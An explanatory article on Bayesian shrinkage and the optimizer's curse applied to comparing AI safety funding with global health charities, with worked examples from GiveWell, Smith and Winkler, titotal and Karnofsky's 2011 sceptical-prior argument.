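# Bayesian shrinkage and the optimizer's curse in choosing AI safety as a cause

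## How causes are compared by expected value

Bayesian shrinkage and the optimizer's curse are statistical ideas about how far to trust an uncertain estimate. Shrinkage means moving a rough estimate toward what one expected before seeing it. The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated. Both matter in cause selection, which means choosing which of the world's problems to spend money or a career on by comparing how much good a dollar does in each. People who choose this way often put AI safety near the top, based on very rough estimates. AI safety here means research and policy work that aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

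Comparing causes this way is common in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find the uses of money and time that help others most. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, looks for the programs that save or improve the most lives per dollar, mostly in global health. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, began as a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, became independent in 2017, and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it had by then directed more than $4 billion to areas including global health, animals, AI safety and effective altruism itself. A funder with such varied interests has to compare what a dollar achieves when spent on mosquito nets and when spent on AI research. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that doubts about the likelihood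 of an AI catastrophe may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive to fund.

Comparing causes by expected value means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each cause, and comparing the totals. GiveWell explains expected value with a raffle ticket for a $10,000 car. A ticket with a one in 500 chance of winning has an expected value of $20, although the buyer will get either the car or nothing. An option can therefore have a high expected value even if it will most likely achieve nothing.

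### The estimate for AI safety

The usual estimate for AI safety is a product of three factors:

good per dollar = chance of catastrophe × share of that chance removed per dollar × value at stake

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, uses round numbers to estimate how much spending on AI safety could reduce the risk of catastrophe. They assume a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction in the coming century. This figure is deliberately low, since they read expert judgment as pointing to 1–10%. They then suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would cut that chance by a hundredth, from 0.1% to 0.099%. That is an absolute reduction of one in 100,000 for $1 billion, or one in a trillion for $100.

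The value at stake is the expected number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main figure, 10¹⁸ as a low one, and 10¹⁴ as a "restricted" one for a future in which humanity never leaves Earth and digital minds never exist. On these figures, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving a trillion, a million, or 100 lives, respectively. They estimate that $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives, or one life per $4,000. Even on the restricted figure, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good per dollar.

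The 1% in this calculation is a relative reduction, which lowers a 0.1% risk by 0.001 percentage points. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against confusing this with an absolute reduction. An absolute reduction of one percentage point would be a thousand times as large.

Expected-value arguments for reducing existential risk do not have to count future generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses much the same product to ask what share of its income a society should devote to the problem. He multiplies the effectiveness of spending (0.01) by the risk (1%) by the value of an average American's remaining life (180 times a year's consumption) and gets 1.8%, giving no weight to people not yet born. Jones does not compare AI safety with bed nets, but a discussion on the Effective Altruism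 Forum, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, includes an estimate that removing one percentage point of existential risk for under $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. One percent of eight billion people is 80 million, so the break-even price is about $2,900 a life. This calculation does not establish whether the risk can be reduced at that price.

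### Why its inputs are softer than those for bed nets

In August 2026 GiveWell published its reasons for the largest grant it had ever made, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) gives an expected 67,000 deaths averted and a value of about 16 times the benchmark, the use of money to which GiveWell compares other options. Most of the main inputs are based on measurements. GiveWell estimated the share of children who die before the age of five by averaging three sources, which gave 6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* uses a systematic review to estimate that a net lowers the risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on location.

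GiveWell could also check its prediction afterwards. Its model implied that earlier net campaigns should have cut deaths among young children by at most about 14% in the first year. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*, a national survey showed a fall of 16% among children born in the year after a campaign. This is only modest support, because the margin of error included no effect, but the prediction could have failed the test. The grant's cost-effectiveness is still quite uncertain, partly because other funders may cut their own malaria budgets in response to so large a grant. GiveWell's range from the 25th to the 75th percentile runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times the benchmark, a factor of about four.

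No comparable evidence exists for AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on what the work achieves per dollar. Nobody can run a trial comparing worlds with and without safety research, because there is only one world, and there are no death records to average for a catastrophe that has never happened.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 post by a first-year university student choosing a career, shows how much an expected value estimate can depend on one input. It values one additional safety researcher at the equivalent of about $5 million a year in donations to GiveWell. Available estimates of the chance of catastrophe included 0.38% from a panel of forecasters with strong track records, 3% from specialists in the same tournament, and a median of 5% from a survey of AI researchers. The post used 0.75%, which the student attributed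 to a forecasting group called Samotsvety. A member of the group then pointed out that its actual figure was 25%. Correcting that number alone multiplies the result roughly 33-fold. The student has since warned that other inputs are probably wrong too, and endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The second factor has weaker support. The student assumed that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk, a figure at the low end of a range one forum commenter suggested, and said that nobody has measured it.

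The value at stake needs careful estimation, even though it looks like the safest of the three factors because any large number seems to do. Thorstad reworked a published estimate of the value of preventing engineered pandemics, which assumed that humanity would survive for a million years unless a pandemic ended it. If other dangers add up to a large risk in every century, most of that future never happens, even if pandemics are prevented. The cost of each life-year saved rose about 400-fold with a total risk of 20% per century, but hardly changed with a total risk of 1%. His example concerns biology, but the AI estimate includes the same term.

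All this helps explain why donors have no AI safety counterpart to GiveWell. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for one. Michael Dickens, who builds such models, replied that an evaluator would have to make up some of the inputs, that readers would disagree widely about them, and that changing them would radically change the answer. He still thought people should do more of this work. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and earlier at GiveWell, added that the field changes faster than anyone can study it. By her account, one study GiveWell relies on took eight years. She also pointed to inputs that no study could supply, such as how to weigh people who do not yet exist.

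### Estimate, error and prior

An option's *true value* is the good it would actually do per dollar. Nobody observes this directly, so evaluators rely on an *estimate*. The *error* is the difference between the estimate and the true value. The *error spread*, written σ, is the standard deviation of the error, roughly its typical size.

Since causes can differ by factors of thousands, it often makes sense to measure the spread in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If GiveWell's uncertainty about the nets is close to a normal curve on that scale, the range above gives a σ of about 0.4, a factor of two or three either way. The AI estimate multiplies three factors, so their errors compound. If each factor has an independent error spread of one order of magnitude, which is an illustrative guess, the product has a spread of √3, or about 1.7, orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about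 50 either way.

An estimate is *unbiased* if it is correct on average. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) instead uses the word for an estimate that seems as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. An estimate can meet the second definition without meeting the first. Suppose an option's true value is 10, and an evaluator is equally likely to estimate it at 1 or at 100. The estimate is too low as often as it is too high, and by the same factor, but the average estimate is 50.5, about five times the true value.

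A *prior* is the distribution of true values one expects before seeing the estimate. It has a centre and a *prior spread*, τ, which is large if options of this kind differ greatly in how much good they do. Combining the prior with the estimate by Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, which is what one should believe after seeing the estimate. Its average is the posterior mean, and its midpoint is the posterior median.

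### Shrinkage

Websites that rank things by customer reviews run into the problem of unreliable estimates all the time. GiveWell's 2011 post quotes the formula that BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, was using:

weighted rank = v/(v+m) × R + m/(v+m) × C

R is the beer's average review, v is its number of reviews, and C is the average across all beers on the site, which was then 3.66 out of 5. The site had set m at 10. In effect, every beer starts with ten reviews at the site average, and real reviews gradually outweigh them.

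Suppose one beer has three reviews, all five stars, and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The first has the higher raw average, but under the formula it scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or 3.97, while the second scores 4.70. Shrinkage moves both scores toward 3.66, and it moves the first much further because that beer has only three reviews.

The choice of m can decide which beer ranks higher. If the newcomer had 20 five-star reviews, it would score 4.55 and still rank below the established beer. With m set at 1 instead of 10, it would score 4.94 and rank above the established beer's 4.74. GiveWell noted that the site offered no formal justification for choosing ten. The site knew the average rating of its own beers, but for a charity it is unclear even which average to use (health charities, all charities, all altruistic spending?). This difficulty recurs throughout GiveWell's case against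 taking such estimates literally.

Estimates of good per dollar come with no count of reviews, so GiveWell used a more general model and asked Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, to write up what it implied. If the prior and the error both follow normal curves, then

adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior centre, where w = 1/(1 + (σ/τ)²)

The weight w is the share of the adjusted figure that comes from the estimate. Here Bayes' rule weights the estimate by 1/σ² and the prior centre by 1/τ², so w is the first weight divided by the sum of both, which equals 1/(1 + (σ/τ)²). The beer formula has the same form, because its weight v/(v+m) equals 1/(1 + m/v), with m/v in place of (σ/τ)². Setting m to 10 means assuming that reviews of a single beer have ten times the variance of true quality across the site's beers.

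For quantities that range over orders of magnitude, the same formula works on the logarithms. Take an option that an evaluator puts at 1,000 times the benchmark, and a prior centred on the benchmark itself:

| Error spread against prior spread | w | 1,000 times the benchmark becomes |
|---|---|---|
| σ = τ/2 | 0.8 | 251 times |
| σ = τ | 0.5 | 32 times |
| σ = 2τ | 0.2 | 4 times |
| σ = 3τ | 0.1 | 2 times |

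These are posterior medians. The posterior mean is higher, because a small chance of a very large value raises the mean but not the median. If both spreads are one order of magnitude, the median is 32 and the mean is about 119. A donor who maximises expected value should care about the mean.

Whether and how much correction lowers AI safety's figure is a separate question from whether it changes the cause's place in the ranking. If two options share the same prior and the same w, shrinkage multiplies the gap between them by w and keeps their order. The order can change when the higher estimate is also less certain, as with the three five-star reviews. If the option in the table is compared with one solidly known to do 10 times as much good as the benchmark, the table option's median falls behind once w drops below one third. This happens when σ exceeds about 1.4 times τ, but nobody has measured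 either spread for AI safety.

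## Why the highest of several uncertain estimates is usually too high

Shrinkage adjusts each estimate separately, but choosing a cause means comparing several estimates and taking the highest, which adds another error. An option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the evaluator overestimated it, so its results tend to fall short of its estimate.

James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, named the tendency for the highest estimate to be too high the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), they consider three options that are each worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each one, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who always believes the highest estimate will therefore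 overestimate that option's value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, however carefully she made each estimate.

More options make the overestimate larger, at a slowing rate:

| Number of options, all equally good | Average overestimate of the top one, in error spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

The figure for 30 comes from a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011), an early attempt to apply the result to philanthropy. Muehlhauser imagines Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, being sceptical of a complex analysis in which reducing existential risk from AI has astronomical expected value. Muehlhauser concludes that some scepticism is justified.

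Since causes differ by factors, the same arithmetic works in orders of magnitude. Suppose three causes do equal good per dollar, and the error spread for each is 1.7 orders of magnitude, the illustrative figure given earlier for AI safety. The highest estimate will be too high by about 1.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of nearly 30. With an error spread of 0.4 orders of magnitude, roughly that of GiveWell's estimate for nets, the factor is about two.

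### The proof

The result does not depend on normal errors, or on the options being equally good. Call the truly best option B and the option with the top estimate T. They may be the same option, but the evaluator cannot tell. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Then

V(T) − μ(T) ≥ V(B) − μ(T) ≥ V(B) − μ(B)

The first step holds because T has the highest estimate, so V(T) is at least V(B). The second holds because B has the highest true value, so μ(T) is at most μ(B). Averaged over all the errors the evaluator might have made, the right-hand side is zero, because the estimate of B is unbiased and which option is B doesn't depend on the estimates. The left-hand side is the overestimate of the chosen option, so its average must be zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in this form, as does *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*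 (2019), a blog post on machine learning. The post adds that the average is exactly zero only if the evaluator is certain to pick B.

The errors need not be independent or equal in size, but the proof does require the estimates to be correct on average. It is not enough for them to be as likely to be too high as too low. If the logarithms of the estimates are correct on average, the same proof works on the logarithms, and the overestimate is then measured in orders of magnitude.

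### How fast the curse fades when options differ

Equal options are the worst case, because errors alone decide which of them wins. To see what happens as options move apart, Smith and Winkler gave their three options true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, still with an error spread of one. They got the disappointment figures wrong. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the mistake, which was in their simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction:

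| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment as first printed | Corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the options are one error spread apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the printed 0.22. The analyst picks the best option almost three-quarters of the time but still overestimates it substantially. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's 2019 notes.

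In the bottom rows, where Δ is two or three error spreads, the top estimate is nearly right. AI safety could belong there if it does thousands of times more good per dollar than the alternatives. But Δ is the gap between true values, and a donor sees only the gap between estimates, which a large error in one of them can make wide even when Δ is small.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Others had made similar arguments before Smith and Winkler. In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, writing for petroleum engineers, argued that the company that wins an auction for drilling rights tends to be the one that most overestimated the oil. In 1974, Brown applied similar reasoning to firms' revenue forecasts for their own investment projects. In 1984, Harrison and March studied the gap between what a decision maker expected and what she got. They called it postdecision surprise, a term Smith and Winkler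 adopted.

In auctions, this effect is called the winner's curse. Many bidders each estimate the value of one object, while in cause selection one evaluator estimates the value of many, but in both cases the highest estimate determines the outcome. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* reports an experiment in which people bid on jars of coins. The winner's curse grew with the number of bidders and with their uncertainty about the jars' contents.

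### Why posterior means need no further penalty

Smith and Winkler's remedy is the Bayesian correction described earlier, with the options ranked by their posterior means instead of their raw estimates.

Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the curse completely if the prior and the error spreads are right. The estimates determine which option that is, and its posterior mean is by definition its average true value given everything the evaluator has seen. Her expected disappointment is therefore zero, however many options she compared.

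One of Muehlhauser's readers objected that the adjusted figures are just new estimates, so the highest of them should also be too high. But the adjustment has already removed the luck one should expect at each level of estimate. For a given true value, raw estimates average out to that value. The evaluator knows only the estimates, however, and among options with a high raw estimate, positive errors are more common than negative ones. The adjusted figures are posterior means, and among all options with a posterior mean of 200, the true values average 200. Picking the highest posterior mean therefore does not favour options with lucky errors.

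Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian's conclusion about an option is the same whether she chose it in advance or because it scored highest. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked this with simulated drug compounds. The true effects had a prior variance of 1 and the measurements an error variance of 4, so the correct weight on a measurement was 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Senn simulated the compounds in groups of ten. He took one compound at random from each of 500 groups, and the one with the highest measurement from each of another 500. He then fitted a line to each set, relating true effect to measured effect. The slope was 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the winners. Shrinkage lowered the winners' estimates by more because their measurements were much higher, but the weight was the same.

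An evaluator who has already shrunk her estimates properly should therefore not reduce them again to account for having looked at many causes, since that would apply the same correction twice.

*Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn 2013) illustrates an exception by splitting 200 measurements of a single treatment into ten batches of 20. If someone reports only the best batch, a Bayesian has to allow for that, because the other nine batches are evidence about the same treatment. Bayesian estimates are immune to selection among options when all the evidence on each option is available, but not to selection of the most striking of several estimates of one option.

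### When the correction changes the choice

If all the options share the same prior and the same weight w, shrinkage keeps their order. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that a naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will achieve is too optimistic, even though the decisions themselves are not bad. For a donor whose options meet these conditions, the correction matters mainly when she compares the winner with something outside the ranking, such as an option whose value she knows well.

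When some estimates are noisier than others, choosing the highest can mean passing over a better option whose estimate is more reliable. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents and a number showing how noisy that estimate is. The first box has an estimate of 50 with no noise, so it holds 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each. Their estimates have errors of up to 19 coins either way, and the highest is 60. Five of the nine estimates are above 50, but each of those boxes is a worse choice than the first.

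*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, simulates an evaluator ranking 30 charities by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The charities' true values are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, and the evaluator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the top estimate was typically too high by about 50 lives per million dollars, or 25%. The evaluator picked the best charity slightly more than half the time.

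The 25% can also be worked out by hand. The estimates have a spread of √(100² + 50²), or about 112. On average, the highest of 30 estimates is about 2.04 spreads above the centre, or 228 lives. The weight w is 1/(1 + (50/100)²), or 0.8, so the expected true value is 0.8 × 228, or about 182. The top estimate is therefore 1/w, or 1.25, times the expected true value, which makes it 25% too high.

titotal then made half of the charities "speculative", with an error spread of 200, and kept the rest "grounded" at 50. The true values still came from the same curve, so neither group was better on average. A naive evaluator chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, and in about 70% of runs she chose wrongly. Donors who ignored the speculative charities altogether and funded the top grounded one saved nearly twice as many lives.

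The factor of two also follows from the weights. The true value of the top pick averages c × τ × √w, where τ is the prior spread, w is the weight on the estimate, and c depends only on the number of options. The weight is 0.8 for grounded charities and 0.2 for speculative ones. With the same τ and c for both groups, the ratio is √(0.8/0.2) = 2, so the best-looking grounded charity is on average worth twice the best-looking speculative one. Larger errors raise the top estimate but lower the average true value of the top pick, because the ranking depends more on noise.

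After correction, an estimate of 250 lives falls to 200 for a grounded charity and to 50 for a speculative one, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to tie. When titotal ranked the charities by adjusted value, the evaluator chose a grounded one 90% of the time and chose correctly in about 75% of runs. This saved more lives on average than always funding the top grounded charity or always funding the top speculative one, because the evaluator could still fund a speculative charity when its estimate was high enough. The top pick was also now as likely to exceed its adjusted estimate as to fall short of it. An evaluator could easily double count the correction here. Shrinking 250 to 200 and then subtracting another 50 lives for having looked at 30 charities would make the estimate 50 lives too low on average.

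How far this applies to AI safety depends on one assumption in the model, which titotal states openly, that speculative and grounded charities have the same spread of true values. Suppose speculative charities' true values had a spread of 400 rather than 100. With an error spread of 200, their estimates would get a weight of 0.8, the same as those of grounded charities. The best-looking speculative charity would then save four times as many lives as the best-looking grounded one, and the naive evaluator who nearly always funds speculative work would nearly always be right. Greaves and MacAskill in effect make this kind of claim for AI safety. If the number of future lives really is enormous, work that affects them has a far wider range of possible true values than bed nets do, and an evaluator who gives both the same prior assumes that it doesn't.

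### What happens when the prior is wrong

An evaluator can apply the Bayesian correction without error and still get a badly wrong answer if the spreads she uses are wrong. When 30 of titotal's speculative charities are ranked, the top estimate averages about 456 lives, and the true value of that charity averages about 91. If the evaluator believes the prior spread is 400 when it is really 100, she will give the estimate a weight of 0.8 and expect 365 lives, about four times the true value. If she believes the prior spread is 50, she will use a weight of about 0.06 and expect 27 lives, less than a third of the true value.

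*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains why the guarantee fails here. The proof averages over the true values twice, first using the evaluator's prior to compute posterior means, then using the actual distribution of true values to compute the expected results. The two averages cancel only if the prior matches the actual distribution. The post argues that people's priors are usually wider than that distribution, because people use wide priors to express ignorance. The correction then removes only part of the curse, and if the prior is wide enough, w is close to 1 and the correction does almost nothing.

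Dawid himself warned that choosing what to examine after seeing the data, especially by picking the best, can "enormously" inflate how much the conclusion depends on the prior, in a remark that the philosopher Deborah Mayo passed on beneath Senn's 2013 post. Senn explains that the rival estimates drop out of the calculation because a normal prior with a known centre and spread contains a surprising amount of information. Stating such a prior amounts to having seen the exact true values of thousands of similar options, and anyone who knew that much would learn nothing further from nine rival estimates.

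Nobody has seen the true values of thousands of causes, so an evaluator can treat the centre of the prior as uncertain and use the other estimates to help locate it. Smith and Winkler suggest such a hierarchical prior, and Senn works through an example in which a drug compound has a measured effect of 3, the prior is centred on 0 with a variance of 1, and the error variance is a half. The simple prior gives a posterior mean of 2. Now suppose the compound belongs to a chemical class whose other tested members averaged 1. If the statistician believes that all members of a class are equally effective, and five have been tested, including this one, Senn's formula gives about 1.3. If half of the prior variance lies within classes, it gives 2 again, and if more than half does, it gives slightly more than 2.

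How much the other options matter to an estimate depends on a judgment about which options belong together. It is hard to say which group AI safety belongs to. The group could be global health programmes, research on unproven technologies, or past attempts to prevent disasters that had never happened. The estimate for AI safety would shrink toward a different average in each case.

titotal lists practical obstacles to setting the weights. An evaluator never sees true values, so the spread of her estimates mixes real differences with errors. In the simple model she could separate them if she knew the error spread, because the variance of the estimates is the sum of the two variances. To measure the error spread, though, she would need a record of predictions and outcomes, and such records exist mostly where uncertainty is already low. She would also have to know how much checking the top options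 had been through. Extra scrutiny of a leading charity tends to bring its estimate down as errors come to light, and a full correction on top of that would overshoot.

Some methods of correcting this bias don't need a prior. With two independent, unbiased estimates of each option, an evaluator can choose the option with the highest estimate in the first set and use the second set to estimate its value. Since errors in the second set had no influence on the choice, the expected disappointment is zero. The drawback, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes, is that each task uses only part of the evidence. Machine learning researchers do much the same when they choose a model on one set of data and test it on another. For AI safety, a second independent estimate would be hard to get, since two evaluators would probably start from the same few surveys and forecasts. Andrews,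 Kitagawa and McCloskey, in *Inference on Winners*, instead derive estimates of a winner's value that are as likely to be too high as too low, given that it won. Their method corrects the winner's estimate but does not show a donor which option is best.

Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion, doubts that decision makers can supply the probability distributions that the Bayesian remedy requires. He proposes that they set a minimum acceptable result and pick the option that can absorb the largest error before falling below it. An option's robustness is its estimate minus the minimum, divided by its error scale. Suppose a speculative charity has an estimate of 400 lives saved and an error scale of 200, and a grounded one has an estimate of 250 and an error scale of 50. If a donor's minimum is 100 lives, the speculative charity has a robustness of 1.5 and the grounded one has 3, so she prefers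 the grounded charity. If her minimum is above 200, the order reverses. She avoids choosing a prior, but her choice now depends on the minimum she sets, and a donor who wants to do as much good as possible has no obvious minimum to set.

### Pessimism, shared errors and spreading the money

Cautious inputs, such as Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low chance of catastrophe, may not be enough to cancel the curse. In a follow-up in March 2026, titotal tested how much pessimism that would take, using 30 speculative charities with a prior spread of 100 and an error spread of 200. The evaluator had to underestimate each charity by about 350 lives on average, although the best charity truly saves only about 200. An evaluator that pessimistic underestimates each charity about 95% of the time, just to make the top estimate accurate.

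The coin-jar auctions gave a similar result with real people. Thaler (1988) reports that each jar was worth $8.00 and that participants' estimates averaged $5.13, more than a third too low. Even so, the winning bid averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions, $2.01 more than the jar was worth.

Positive correlation between the errors in the estimates weakens the curse, and negative correlation strengthens it. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the evaluator will pick a high one whenever there is one. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the top one is right on average. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high and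 the evaluator always picks it. This example covers only correlation between errors. Accounts of the paper differ on whether correlation makes the curse better or worse, probably because two kinds of correlation are involved.

Correlation between the true values has the opposite effect. It makes the options more similar, which brings the evaluator closer to the worst case, where errors alone determine the ranking. In a follow-up, titotal found both effects. When every charity's estimate was off by the same amount, the ranking was right and the curse disappeared, although all the estimates could still be badly wrong. Ranking the charities gained the donor almost nothing when their true values were highly correlated.

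The estimate for each AI safety project is the product of the chance of catastrophe, the value at stake, and the share of the risk that a dollar removes. Only the last factor differs between projects. An error in the first two multiplies all the estimates equally, so it cannot lead a donor to the wrong AI safety project. But the whole error affects a comparison with global health, because the estimate for bed nets does not include those two factors.

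In titotal's model, splitting the budget evenly among more of the top-ranked charities reduced the average overestimate, because the second and third charities were overestimated by less than the first. But it also saved fewer lives, because lower-ranked charities were worse on average. titotal got the same result when the error spread varied from 1 to 200 across the charities. In that version, a naive evaluator expected about 321 lives from the top pick and got about 111, but still did best by funding it alone. Splitting the money did better in one case, where a single charity had errors ten times as large as the rest and the evaluator did not know it, because some of the money was then likely to go to a charity with a trustworthy estimate. Donors may have other reasons to split their giving, such as a limit on how much money a charity can use.

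Reducing the error helped far more. With an error spread of 200, the top pick among 30 charities saved 85 lives per million dollars. With a spread of 50, it saved 181. titotal imagines a donor with $100 million who can hire researchers to reduce the spread from 200 to 50. If the research were free, the better choice would save 9,600 more lives. She should be willing to pay up to $53 million for it, since the remaining $47 million at 181 lives per million would save as many people as the full $100 million at 85. titotal does not recommend that anyone spend half an endowment on research, and the calculation assumes that money can buy a fourfold cut in error. Surveys and trials can do something like that for malaria nets. A donor cannot pay for a trial of AI safety work, but can pay for better forecasts and closer study of what past grants produced.

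## GiveWell's 2011 argument for a skeptical prior

In a post GiveWell published in August 2011, Holden Karnofsky used shrinkage to argue that donors should not act on rough calculations of good per dollar, however high the result. The post relies on the model Amodei had written up. Karnofsky wanted to do as much good as possible in expectation, but he objected to an approach he called "explicit expected value". Donors using this approach write down a formula, fill it with guesses, and treat the result as the value of a donation because it seems as likely to be too low as too high.

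Karnofsky gave several examples. Will Crouch (now William MacAskill), of the giving-pledge organisation Giving What We Can, had defended a deworming charity by saying that its estimate would still be very good if it wasted a quarter of its money. A rough estimate on a website put political advocacy for foreign aid at 8 to 22 times the value of a health charity. Karnofsky had also met many people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones to support, because so much is at stake that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. The extreme case is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely the threat is, a large enough number of victims would make paying look right.

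Part of Karnofsky's case was intuitive. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. The formula favours the research. He also argued that if donors reasoned this way, charities would have every incentive to hide details that might lower their estimates. He had more confidence in these intuitions than in the mathematics, and said he would probably keep his objections even if the model turned out to be flawed.

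### The mugger and the flat discount

Donors who distrusted their own estimates often multiplied them by 20%, 10% or 1% to be safe. Karnofsky replied that the right reduction depends on how rough the estimate is, how narrow the prior is, and how far the estimate is from the prior. He also argued that even a donor with only vague expectations can't take rough estimates at face value, because people have seen the results of some of their own actions. A prior based on that experience may be wide, but it can still outweigh an estimate with an even wider error.

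He used the mugger to show how large the right reduction can be. Suppose the prior for the value of one's actions has a centre of 0 and a spread of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth X in the same units, but the claim is so rough that the true figure could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky therefore set the error spread at X as well. The weight on the claim is 1/(1 + X²), so

adjusted value = X/(X² + 1)

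A claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 100 becomes about 0.01. Above 1, a larger claim leads to a lower estimate of the action's value.

A flat discount gives very different results for large claims. A donor who thinks a claim has a 99.99% chance of being worthless and a 0.01% chance of being right values a claim of 100 at 0.01, almost exactly what the formula gives. But she values a claim of one million at 100, whereas the formula gives one millionth.

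The fall happens because Karnofsky let the error grow with the claim. Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, doubted that it should grow so fast, and suggested half of X or the square root of X instead. The adjusted values are:

| Claim X | Error spread always 1 | Error spread √X | Error spread X/2 | Error spread X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
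| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With a constant error, the adjusted value rises in proportion to the claim. If the error grows with the square root of the claim, the adjusted value levels off just below 1. If the error grows any faster, the adjusted value eventually falls as the claim grows. Halving Karnofsky's error spread delays the fall and raises the peak, but the adjusted value of large claims still ends up near zero.

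Karnofsky defended his assumption in a follow-up that November, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. If the error equals the claim, the chance that the true value is zero or less stays at 16%, whatever the size of the claim. He thought this reasonable for back-of-the-envelope estimates, because raising such an estimate from 5 to 500 prior spreads does not obviously change the chance that it is completely wrong. He added that if his own calculation for bed nets had come out at a hundredth of a cent per life saved, he would immediately have suspected a mistake.

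When Karnofsky posted *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, one commenter objected that the model counts the same suspicion twice, because the prior already makes high values unlikely and the model also assigns larger errors to high estimates. On the GiveWell blog, Ron Noble objected that if errors are normally distributed and grow with the estimate, a higher estimate implies a greater chance that the charity does enormous harm. For example, an estimate of 100 with a standard deviation of 100, taken alone, implies a 2% chance that the true value is below −100. Karnofsky replied that this problem disappears if the model uses logarithms.

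The follow-up also showed how better evidence can support a high claim. If K independent estimates all equal X, each with an error spread of X, their average has an error spread of X/√K, and the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²/K), which is at most √K/2. A claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1 with one estimate, 0.91 with ten, and 5 with a hundred. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, donors gain more from checking a charity's case from many angles than from refining a number. He warned that formal estimates are usually far from independent because they tend to use the same data and simplifications. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, for example, often use the same few surveys.

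### When an extreme estimate shows that its source is unreliable

A 2012 result by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu gives Karnofsky's assumption some support, although it concerns people's performance. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes their two models, in which simulated agents differ in skill and also experience luck. In one model the luck is random noise, and in the other success makes further success more likely. Denrell and Liu found that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability, depending on whether skill could produce an extreme result or only luck could.

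The same thing can happen to estimates when nobody knows which ones are reliable. Suppose true values have a centre of 0 and a spread of 1, and half of all estimates have an error spread of 0.5 while the other half have an error spread of 5. An estimate of 1 probably comes from the reliable half, and the expected true value is 0.62. The expected true value rises to 0.84 for an estimate of 2 but drops to 0.18 for an estimate of 4, because a reliable method would almost never give a 4.

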